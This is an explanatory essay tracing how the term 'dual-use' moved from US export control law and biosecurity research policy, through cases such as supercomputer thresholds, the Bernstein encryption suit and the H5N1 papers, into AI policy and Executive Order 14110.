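# How "dual-use" entered US AI policy from export controls and biosecurity

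## What did "dual-use" mean in export control law?

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which put the most capable general-purpose AI models into a new legal class called "dual-use foundation models". The term "dual-use" was already decades old. Broadly, it describes something with both an accepted use and a feared one, though the uses in question depend on the field. In export control law, a dual-use item has civilian uses and also military, terrorist or weapons uses. In biosecurity, the term refers to legitimate research whose results somebody could use to do harm. The export control meaning is older and has much more law behind it.

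An executive order is a written instruction from the President to federal agencies. It rests on powers the President already has under the Constitution or a statute, and a later President can cancel it. President Trump cancelled this one on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks; *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) gives OpenAI's ChatGPT as an example. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

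Training consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications, so people measure the size of a training run by counting these operations. Floating-point operations use numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation, while integer operations use whole numbers. The total number of operations measures how much computation went into a model. It is easily confused with operations per second, which measures how fast a machine is. A computer that performs a trillion operations a second takes about eleven and a half days to perform 10^18. The 2023 order had limits of both kinds, while the older export rules on computers used only speed.

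### From CoCom to the Export Control Reform Act

A high-precision machine tool is harder to classify as a weapon than a tank is, because it can shape both car parts and bomb parts. Robert Rosner, in the preface to Harris (2016), *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, traces the modern worry about goods with both civilian and military uses to early Cold War fears that nuclear weapons technology would spread. The obvious concerns were specialty steels, precision manufacturing equipment and powerful computers.

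In 1949 the United States and its West European allies agreed to coordinate what they would refuse to sell to the Soviet bloc, and they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to do it. CoCom met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. Its members kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and a third, the industrial list, for everything else of strategic value. The industrial list covered dual-use goods. It included computers early on, and Khlaaf and her co-authors describe a series of American controls on high-performance computing in the 1970s aimed at the Soviet Union.

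At home, Congress passed a series of statutes, of which the Export Administration Act of 1979 mattered longest. It let the Commerce Department require licences for sensitive goods, and Commerce carried it out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main American controls on civilian technology. The Act was temporary, and Congress repeatedly let it lapse. It expired on August 20, 2001, as GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) recounts, and President George W. Bush kept the regulations in force by executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. They rested on those emergency powers for the next seventeen years.

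CoCom closed in March 1994, after the collapse of the Soviet bloc. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, drew up its first lists in 1996, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods and technologies. It had 42 member states when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The members agree on what belongs on the lists, but each makes its own licensing decisions, without the veto that CoCom members had over one another's sales to the East. Because Russia was a founding member, the arrangement could hardly name an adversary, and it refers instead to "destabilizing accumulations" of weapons. The United States continued to sort countries by its level of concern about them.

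The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed most of the 1979 Act and gave export controls a permanent basis. It also defined "dual-use" in statute. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, an item is dual-use if it has civilian applications and also "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications".

The regulations use slightly different wording. In section 730.3 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013), the term describes items with "civil applications as well as terrorism and military" uses or uses related to weapons of mass destruction. This description does not set the legal scope of the EAR. BIS presents "dual use" as a term people often use for the items it controls, and refers readers to section 734.3 for the actual scope, which is wider. The EAR also cover purely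 civilian items and some purely military ones that do not warrant State Department control, such as old-fashioned steel army helmets. An earlier version of the section, *General Information* (2001), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, was more explicit that this was informal usage, calling "dual use" a "convenient term" and a "short-hand".

The term "dual-use" mostly served as shorthand to distinguish goods from munitions. The State Department controls weapons and other defence articles under a separate statute, the Arms Export Control Act, and separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* defines a defence item as one that meets the criteria of the U.S. Munitions List or performs equivalently to something on it. Exporters of dual-use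 goods have to work out whether a foreign sale needs a licence, whereas munitions exporters assume that almost any foreign sale does.

Across the three definitions, the list of uses of concern grows while the civilian part stays the same. The 2001 text includes military and "other strategic uses", with nuclear as the example. The 2013 text adds terrorism, and the 2018 statute adds law enforcement.

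### How a control works

The exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled items. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* lists its ten categories, which run from nuclear (0) to propulsion systems and space vehicles (9). Each entry has a code. In 4A003, the 4 is the category for computers, the A means equipment (software is D and technology is E), and the 003 identifies digital computers.

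The entry describes the item and usually sets a technical threshold above which the control applies. For one type of semiconductor laser, the threshold was 15 watts of output until 2023, when BIS raised it to 25 because stronger lasers were on sale in countries outside Wassenaar. In the same rule, BIS removed technical data on four manufacturing processes. The data had been on the list unchanged since 1996, and by then makers of golf clubs and cars were using the processes.

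Whether an item that meets the description needs a licence also depends on its destination, buyer and end use. The entry gives reasons for control, such as national security or nuclear nonproliferation, which the exporter checks against the destination. An exception may apply. BIS also publishes an Entity List of foreign organisations that it thinks are too likely to divert goods to weapons programmes or similar uses, and a sale to one of them can need a licence even if the product is unremarkable. An item removed from the Control List remains subject to the regulations in a residual class, EAR99, and an exporter who knows that it is going to a missile programme must still apply for a licence. Officials from Defense, Energy and State review applications alongside Commerce.

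The computer rules of 1996 show how much work the destination and the buyer do. The unit was the MTOPS, a million theoretical operations per second, and the executive branch had sorted the world's countries into four tiers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), by the auditing agency of Congress, gives the details. Take a machine of 5,000 MTOPS:

- To a buyer in Western Europe or Japan (Tier 1) it could go without a licence, as could any computer.
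- To Latin America (Tier 2) it could also go freely, because the line there was 10,000 MTOPS.
- To a civilian company in China, India or Russia (Tier 3) no licence was necessary below 7,000 MTOPS.
- To a military institute in the same city the exporter needed a licence, because for military buyers the line was 2,000.
- To Iran or Libya (Tier 4) the sale was essentially out of the question.

Nothing about the computer changes from one line to the next.

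### Conversations as exports, and the exception for publishing

In export control law, "technology" means the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. People carry information in their heads, so the 2018 Act, like the regulations before it, counts the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. Lawyers call this a "deemed export." A demonstration or an oral briefing counts as a release. For example, an Ohio company exports a controlled design if it explains the design to one of its own engineers who is not a US citizen or permanent resident and has no protected status, such as refugee status.

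The numerical thresholds therefore apply to sharing technology with employees as well as to shipping goods. In its 2023 rule, BIS raised the performance level up to which firms could share computer development and production technology with foreign nationals under a standing exception. It tripled the level for nationals of Tier 3 countries and more than quadrupled it for nationals of Tier 1 countries. BIS took the new figures from industry groups and reasoned that faster progress in American computer manufacturing would also help American military technology.

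An exclusion for published information limits this reach. Technology and most software fall outside the EAR once their owner has made them available to the public without restricting further distribution. The exclusion covers journal articles, library books, talks at open conferences, and web pages that anyone can read. The results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish get similar treatment. The exclusion exists partly because export controls can't keep public information from foreign governments, and partly because of the First Amendment. As a result, someone may need a licence to share a design with one foreign colleague but not to publish it for everyone. The exclusion later also covered model weights that companies put on the internet for anyone to download.

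### The computer limits

The performance threshold for computers has had the most public history of any number on the Control List, and it is the closest ancestor of the compute thresholds in AI policy. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) describes how to calculate a computer's "composite theoretical performance". The rate at which each processor can do arithmetic is adjusted for the length of the numbers it handles, and the results for all the processors are combined into one figure. The rule raised the legal definition of a supercomputer from 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to 1,500, and the government was already negotiating with its partner in the supercomputer regime to raise it to 2,000.

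GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the US government revised the export control threshold for high-performance computers seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it nearly a thousandfold. The revisions were most frequent toward the end of that period. President Clinton announced one on January 19, 2001, his last full day in office, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002).

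| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Where it applied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 1,500 (before: 195) | definition of a "supercomputer" | Bureau of Export Administration |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military buyers, 7,000 civilian | Tier 3 countries | GAO |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, all buyers | GAO |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 | *High Performance Computers* |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 | GAO |

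Ordinary progress in chips explains much of this. In 2006 the EAR still set a threshold of 6 MTOPS for certain anti-terrorism controls, roughly the performance of an Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s. But raising the limits could not fix a second problem. The rules covered individual machines, and by the late 1990s people had learned to wire cheap machines together. Government and industry experts told GAO in 2000 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single computer was 28,000. Clemson University in South Carolina had one such cluster, and a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country, had another. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clustering "leads to a false sense of security".

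Officials disagreed about how far clusters defeated the control. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster is easier to build than to run, because without a vendor's software the staff must do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match a stand-alone high-performance computer, but a year later the State Department told GAO that effective control was no longer possible.

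Industry also influenced the threshold. The rise to 190,000 MTOPS followed a letter from a trade group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, and the White House justified it to Congress by predicting that ten named companies would have servers of that power widely on sale by early 2002. When GAO checked with the companies, it found that one of the ten, Unisys, was making such a server in May 2002. The United States had also raised the threshold without the consent of its Wassenaar partners. They adopted the same figure in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announces the matching change to the American list a year later.

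In 2006 BIS gave up on the unit itself. As it explained in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the old formula counted short, simple operations of the kind that multimedia chips do, and so could overstate a machine's scientific power by as much as a factor of two. It also rated ordinary hardware too close to the vector supercomputers (machines that work on whole rows of numbers at once) that weapons designers and codebreakers valued. The replacement, "adjusted peak performance", counts only high-precision floating-point operations and weights them by architecture:

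APP = 0.9 × (trillions of operations per second on vector processors) + 0.3 × (the same on other processors)

The result is in Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT), and the new limit was 0.75 WT. A vector machine therefore reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion. BIS admitted that the weights were rough approximations, but they tied the number more closely to the machines the government cared about.

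Limits set with the better formula went out of date just as steadily. BIS raised the limit again in 2011, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it once more. By early 2023 it was 29 WT, and that March BIS raised it to 70 WT. The largest servers were approaching the old limit, and banks, hospitals and genetics researchers wanted more of them. BIS expected the new limit to leave room for "a few years' growth" and not to change the number of licence applications.

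Whether this was a failure depends on what the limit was for. If the purpose was to keep the fastest computers from rivals and preserve a lead, the limit had to rise as computers got faster, and a fixed one would only have burdened sellers of office equipment. The Defense Department reasoned along these lines in 2006, adding that most of the computers in question would be obsolete in three to six years. GAO answered that a computer too old to interest the Pentagon could still be militarily useful to a country with nothing better. Of 29 computers that Commerce had licensed since 2002 only with extensive conditions, all but one could now go to countries such as China and Russia without a licence or conditions.

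In 1998 Congress required the President, each time he raised the speed threshold for export controls, to assess every military use of the newly decontrolled computers and the effect on national security. GAO found the assessment inadequate in 2000, 2002 and 2006. Defense replied in 2006 that a complete list of military applications was impractical. For a decade the government could say fairly precisely how fast a computer was and what the market was selling, but not at what speed a computer became dangerous. That seems to me the most telling part of the record for later AI policy.

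### Encryption and the problem of code

Encryption software strained the system differently, because the controlled item was something a person could write down. Through the early 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the source code with a paper explaining it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and officials said he did. He sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

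The case, *Bernstein v. United States*, depended on how the court understood source code. Bernstein's lawyers argued that it is a language scientists use to express ideas to one another, so a licence requirement lets the government decide in advance who may speak. The government answered that its concern was what code makes a computer do, not the ideas it expresses, and that it wanted to keep that function from foreign targets of American intelligence. The case was hard because both descriptions of source code are true.

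In 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech under the First Amendment and, later that year, that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. By the time of the second ruling, President Clinton had moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department's dual-use rules. Unlike other published material, published encryption code in electronic form remained subject to those rules, although a printed book of the same code could be exported freely. Patel ruled against the new rules as well, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed with her by two votes to one, mainly because officials had nearly unlimited discretion and applicants had no assurance of a prompt decision or of review by a court.

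The full court voted to rehear the case, which voided the panel's opinion as precedent. In January 2000, Commerce relaxed its rules so that people could post publicly available encryption source code online if they notified the government. The suit ended in 2003 with no final ruling on the constitutional question. It is difficult to say how much Bernstein's suit contributed to the rule change, because Commerce had also faced years of pressure from software companies that were losing foreign customers to competitors with stronger products. Moving encryption from one list to the other had not by itself allowed anyone to publish, but it had given the decision to a department that had to answer to exporters.

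### The favourable meaning

In the same years the Pentagon was using "dual-use" as praise. Defence budgets were shrinking after the Cold War, and commercial electronics were now better than much of what military contractors made to order. Pentagon officials wanted technology that could serve both markets, so that civilian sales would pay for development and the armed forces could buy at commercial prices. In 1993 the Clinton administration launched the Technology Reinvestment Project, which paid companies to develop such products jointly. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the services to prefer commercial and performance standards to military specifications.

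In procurement, "dual-use" also meant that a technology had both civil and military customers, but the military buyer was the Pentagon rather than the foreign militaries that worried export officials. Republicans in Congress attacked the Reinvestment Project as industrial policy and soon ended its funding, but the procurement meaning remained in defence law and is still used by investors to describe start-ups that sell to the Pentagon.

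### What came with the word

The 2023 order used "dual-use" as a term of caution, and export control already had a settled way of regulating technology that was dual-use in this sense, starting with the item itself. Harris observes that the American and European definitions are based on a technology's inherent characteristics, while some others are based on who uses it and in what setting. Buyers and end uses also affect licensing, as in the 1996 computer rules, but officials consider them after identifying the item by a product description and, very often, a number.

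The danger this law addresses is also a foreign one. Congress's statement of policy in the 2018 Act covers other countries' military potential, weapons proliferation, terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure. It includes human rights as an aim of foreign policy. Under the Act, officials must also weigh how controls affect the American economy, so exporters can always argue for looser controls on that ground.

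A security bureau in the Commerce Department administers dual-use export controls, and it works more with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State than with the public. In 1994 the bureau, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, redefined "supercomputer" without the usual notice and comment period, on the ground that the rule involved a "military or foreign affairs function". Companies could still make their case informally, and computer makers did. People in the United States whom a civilian product had harmed through fraud or discrimination had no role in the procedure and no reason to seek one.

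## How did biosecurity give the term a second meaning?

In biology, "dual-use" first had its export control meaning. In 1992 the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, agreed to control 53 pathogens, ten toxins and seven types of equipment, as Harris recounts in *Dual-Use Threats*. Its members were worried about other governments. Iraq had built biological weapons with help from Western suppliers, and the Soviet programme had employed some 65,000 people, many of them in what looked like civilian drug research. Before 2001, Harris writes, officials treated biological danger as a problem of either state weapons programmes or laboratory safety.

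Two events in 2001 involved dangers that export checks on shipments to foreign buyers did not cover. In February, Australian scientists looking for a contraceptive to control wild mice reported in a journal article that they had unexpectedly made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and readers worried that someone could apply the finding to smallpox. That autumn, an unknown sender used the American mail to send anthrax spores to news organisations and members of Congress, killing five people and injuring seventeen.

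### The Fink report

In 2004 a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* quotes the committee's description of the term's older meaning in arms control, "technologies intended for civilian application" that also have military uses. The committee also used the term in a second sense, describing a "dual use dilemma" in which people can use the same biological techniques legitimately for human benefit or misuse them for bioterrorism.

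The feared user was now a terrorist where it had been an army. The object of concern changed too, from technologies to research, which *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* treats as a departure from export controls and similar rules on materials. The committee listed seven classes of "experiments of concern" that it thought experts should review before anyone carried them out. They were experiments that would:

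- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe dangerous;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of species it infects;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

Unlike the Commerce Control List, which describes items, this list describes research results, and only its last entry mentions weapons. Researchers working on vaccines or drug resistance might have good reasons to seek any of the other six results, or might produce one by accident, as the Australians did. The committee wanted review to start early because scientists have usually shared much of a paper with colleagues, at conferences and in conversation, before they submit it.

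### "Of concern" and "directly misapplied"

On the committee's advice, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. Nearly all of biology was dual-use in the new sense, so in 2007 the board proposed a narrower category, "dual use research of concern" (DURC). According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the category covers research whose findings or products might be "directly misapplied by others" to threaten public health, agriculture, animals, the environment or materiel, if the danger can be "reasonably anticipated" from what scientists know at the time.

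Each part of this definition excludes something. "Of concern" excludes most of biology, where misuse is conceivable but nobody has a particular reason to fear it. "Directly" excludes work that a wrongdoer could use only after much more research, such as most basic studies of how viruses enter cells. "Misapplied" excludes accidents, such as a technician catching the virus under study and infecting her family.

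The words "by others" distinguish the scientist from whoever misuses the research, which was fair to the mousepox team. That distinction fits the anthrax letters less well, because in 2008 the FBI identified Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence scientist, as the likely sender. The words "reasonably anticipated" exclude surprises such as the mousepox result. A reviewer would probably have approved the Australians' original proposal. The government's later wording, which the National Academies also reproduce, dropped "by others" and raised the threshold from a threat to "a significant threat with broad potential consequences".

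### The H5N1 papers

The board's hardest case, in 2011, involved H5N1, a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but had killed more than half of the patients with confirmed infections. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both studies. The scientists wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic and which changes in wild viruses should alarm health officials.

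Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board, as quoted by the National Academies, feared that full publication would help "some person, organization or government" to make similar viruses for harmful purposes. Critics replied that laboratories tracking bird flu needed those details, and that scientists could not check the results without them. In January the leading influenza researchers agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

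For a while officials hoped to give the full papers only to people who needed them, but nobody found a workable way to do it. Export law was one obstacle, because its exclusion for published information does not protect details that an author keeps from the public. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months.

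For some months, Fouchier's manuscript was dual-use in both senses, as research that terrorists might misuse and as technology subject to export controls. The Dutch government told him that he needed an export licence to send it to an American journal because it contained controlled technology. He applied under protest and got the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether a government may require an export licence for a scientific paper.

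### From oversight to prohibition

The first DURC policy came out in March 2012, the same week the board reversed itself. In *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), the White House told agencies to review the research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The stated aim was to keep the benefits of research while minimising misuse of the results. A second policy also gave duties to universities and other institutions. Its draft covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of study (Research Professional News, 2013), and the government released the final version on September 24, 2014 (ASPR, *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*).

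A project needed review only if it involved one of the 15 agents and the scientist expected it to produce one of the seven effects. A committee at the institution then decided whether the project met the definition of DURC. If it did, the institution and the funding agency agreed on a plan to reduce the risk. Ordinary diagnostic work on anthrax did not need review because, although anthrax was on the list, the work was not expected to produce any of the seven effects. The mousepox study, which had started the whole discussion, would not have needed review either, because mousepox was not a listed agent.

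The list also left out coronaviruses. In October 2014 the White House separately paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review of work that might create a potential pandemic pathogen. By then a risky influenza project could fall under two sets of rules with different definitions. In May 2024 the Biden administration merged them into one policy with a longer list of agents, due to take effect a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*.

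The 2024 policy was due to start on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on biological research, which called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. On May 7, NIH (2025) withdrew the instructions it had given grantees in January for complying with the 2024 policy. The activities that the order listed as dangerous gain-of-function research resembled the outcomes that earlier policies had classed as DURC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

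The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The words "dual use" appear in it only in the titles of documents it replaces. The policy forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life-science research in "countries of concern" or by institutions and individuals of concern abroad. Research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work can go ahead only after an independent body has reviewed it.

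The policy now covers a project on any biological agent, not just those on a list, if it could produce one of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes, which range from greater transmissibility to the re-creation of an extinct pathogen, are close to those in the DURC policies. The harm no longer has to involve a wrongdoer, because the definition of consequences includes the uncontrolled spread of an agent. The rule on countries of concern has more in common with export control than with anything in the Fink report.

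The ban does not cover biological research done entirely on computers, even if it designs new agents, unless the work involves a listed foreign country or entity. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. The White House science office is to convene a group to follow developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with an outright ban on using AI in hazardous projects.

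By late 2026 this policy had formally replaced DURC, but agencies were still putting it into effect. Research that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency issued its own requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and in September NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described it as paused. One section of the policy gave agencies 120 days, until November 17, to write their guidance, and another gave them 180 days, until January 2027. "Dual-use" no longer names the federal policy, but people in the field still use the term. CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, filed its report on the new rules, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, under the heading "Dual-Use Research".

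### Four ways to draw the line

Between them, treaties, export laws, UN resolutions and scientists' codes of conduct use four different contrasts to define a feared use.

The distinction between civilian and military use, which comes from export control, depends on who the user is. The distinction between peaceful and non-peaceful use depends on the purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so an army that makes vaccine for its own soldiers is acting peacefully. The distinction between legitimate and illegitimate use depends on whether the user has a right to the activity, and it became more important after 2001 as governments tried to keep weapons materials from terrorists. Most writing on dual-use research of concern (DURC) uses the distinction between benevolent and malevolent use, which is a moral judgment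 about the user's intentions.

| Contrast | Supercomputer | Influenza transmission study | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian / military | Clearly dual-use: weather forecasts, weapons design | Doubtful: armies can't aim a contagious virus | Dual-use, like much office software |
| Peaceful / non-peaceful | Dual-use: reactor safety, bomb design | Dual-use: vaccines, biological weapons | Dual-use, but no treaty defines its peaceful uses |
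| Legitimate / illegitimate | Depends on the owner and the programme | Depends on the laboratory and its approvals | Depends on the user and on local law |
| Benevolent / malevolent | Unclear: people disagree about nuclear deterrence | Clearly dual-use: the standard example | Dual-use: tutoring, fraud |

When an American weapons laboratory simulates a warhead on its supercomputer, the use is military and non-peaceful but legitimate under American law, and whether it is malevolent depends on one's view of nuclear deterrence. The influenza study is nearly the opposite case. *Limits of Dual Use*, by a University of Pennsylvania ethicist in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that a highly lethal pathogen has obvious malign uses but unclear military ones, because nobody can control it after release. That lack of control might not deter an apocalyptic cult. A drug that helps soldiers with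 post-traumatic stress has a single use that is both military and benign. The ethicist calls the older sense of the term more strategic and the newer one more moral.

A language model can count as dual-use under all four contrasts, which makes the label less informative. *Ethical prompting* describes AI as less a discrete technology than something that runs through all the others, and notes that people can repurpose a model almost instantly. The contrasts still give different results for particular uses. Writing scam letters with a model is malevolent and illegal, but not military. An employer who screens job applicants with a biased model, but means no harm, is a civilian with a peaceful purpose. That use is a problem only under the legitimacy contrast, and only where discrimination law applies.

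### Too broad and too narrow

The oldest complaint about the benefit-misuse sense is that it covers everything. The National Academies cite a broad recognition that "almost all advances in life sciences technology" carry some dual-use risk. The usual reply is that policy regulates only the part "of concern", but someone still has to decide which part that is. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* points out that reviewers can hardly foresee how a finding will be misused without knowing what the people who would misuse it are thinking and planning. It still calls for a process to evaluate such research, and warns that badly designed controls could limit science with uncertain effects on security.

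Lists of agents and experiments told a scientist fairly quickly whether she had a problem, but they missed whatever was not on them. The 2026 policy uses broad categories instead, which miss less but make it harder for her to tell whether her work is covered. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will make the rules harder to follow. In a statement quoted by CIDRAP, the microbiologists' society ASM objected that shutting down research in such broadly defined categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Neither approach removes the original problem that the same result can help a vaccine maker prepare for a threat and show someone else how to create it.

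A second complaint is that focusing on misuse draws attention away from accidents. The record offers some support for this. Surveys that the National Academies cite found 4,079 laboratory-acquired infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978, and another 1,267 infections and 22 deaths over the following twenty years. By contrast, the Academies count one serious biosecurity incident in the United States, the anthrax letters. Many opponents of the H5N1 experiments objected because they thought the work was unsafe, not because they feared terrorism.

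Defenders of the DURC definition could answer that rules for accidents already existed, and that a definition about misuse filled the remaining gap. NIH had issued safety guidelines for genetic engineering in the 1970s, and the health department had published a laboratory safety manual in 1984. The death counts are also a poor guide to the worst case, because most of the infections were among laboratory workers, while the fear about H5N1 was of a pandemic, however it started.

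But the safety rules mostly covered how to do an experiment, not whether to do it. NIH's original guidelines had prohibited six types of experiment, but the agency had removed all the prohibitions by 1982. The H5N1 work raised a question about accidents that neither set of rules handled well. Harris reports that in the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention exposed about 84 of its own workers to live anthrax and shipped a mild bird flu contaminated with H5N1, and that staff at an NIH laboratory found forgotten vials of smallpox. When the White House announced its pause that October, it was giving accidents and misuse equal weight. Day-to-day safety is still handled separately. In August 2026, NIH (2026) asked for comments on a draft policy that would extend its old guidelines to all biohazards.

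Some critics object to the politics of the word more than to its scope. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* describes how the debate after 2001 "securitised" the issue, moving it from normal politics to emergency politics, where governments can act quickly and with less democratic procedure. This criticism has some merit, although for most of the next two decades the debate led to committees, guidelines and advice, and very little emergency power. A peace studies scholar at the University of Bradford, replying in *Limits of Dual Use*, agreed that the focus on DURC had led people to neglect less immediate kinds of misuse. He would still keep the term for chemical and biological weapons, because people have used it for so long that a new one would only confuse them.

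### Scientists, editors and funders

A 2002 US statute requires anyone who wants access to the most dangerous pathogens, called select agents, to register and pass a Justice Department background check. By Harris's count, about 11,000 people at 316 facilities had approval in 2014. Export controls had always addressed foreign engineers' access to technology, but chiefly because of their nationality. The biosecurity rules also cover American citizens working in American laboratories, which seemed reasonable after the Ivins case.

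Controlling knowledge was harder. President Reagan had ordered in 1985 that federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted unless the government classified it. The Fink committee endorsed that principle and wanted scientists to govern publication themselves. A group of journal editors had already announced in 2003 that if an editor concluded that a paper's possible harm outweighed its benefits, the editor should ask for changes or reject it. They gave no test for making that judgment, and in 2017 the National Academies found that there was still no agreed test.

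In practice, editors asked for advice and then decided for themselves. In 2005, after the health department raised concerns about a *Science* paper on the reconstructed 1918 pandemic influenza virus, the advisory board reviewed it, approved publication and suggested changes to the text. *Science* published the paper without those changes. Its editor, Donald Kennedy, wrote afterwards that editors should listen thoughtfully to officials, but that officials "can't order the nonpublication of a paper" merely because they think it sensitive. The same year, after a letter from a senior health official, *PNAS*, the journal of the National Academy of Sciences, delayed a paper modelling an attack on the milk supply and met government representatives to discuss their objections.

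Scientists also do much of the checking before an experiment begins. Husbands (2014), in *Responsibilities or Requirements*, calls the scientific community essential to any strategy against biological weapons, particularly for well-intentioned research that others could misuse. The 2026 policy keeps this arrangement but adds penalties. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal involves dangerous gain-of-function research. An official at the institution certifies the statement, and the new independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. For a violation, a funder can cancel current grants and bar the scientist or the institution from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

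These requirements depend on federal funding. An institution that takes federal life-science money must also look for and report risky projects funded by others. Executive Order 14292 called for a strategy on research without federal funding. The 2026 policy leaves that strategy to a working group and notes that a complete ban would need legislation. A self-funded company that takes no federal money is "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight.

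## How did the term reach AI policy?

American biosecurity policy works mainly through federal grants, which the companies building the largest AI models do not need. In *International AI Policy* (2024), a transcript from the Washington think tank CSIS, President Biden's special adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, said that the Defense Department had paid for the early work on nuclear weapons, space and the internet, but that private industry was paying for AI. Export controls also fitted AI poorly, because they cover goods and knowledge that go to foreigners, and Americans use these models at home.

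Researchers and officials had called AI "dual-use" for years before the 2023 executive order. Researchers mostly used the term as biosecurity does, to mean that AI could be beneficial or misused, while officials used it as export control does, to mean that AI had both civilian and military uses.

### Researchers and the benefit-misuse sense

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) combines both senses of "dual-use" in one sentence, which says that people can turn AI systems toward "both civilian and military uses, and more broadly, toward beneficial and harmful ends". The words "more broadly" make the military sense a special case of the moral one. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had backed Daniel Bernstein's suit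 over encryption code.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the label is broad. It describes AI as dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", so researchers may be unable to avoid work that can be used for harm. For example, software that looks for security holes helps both attackers and defenders, and a drone that delivers parcels needs much the same abilities as one that delivers explosives.

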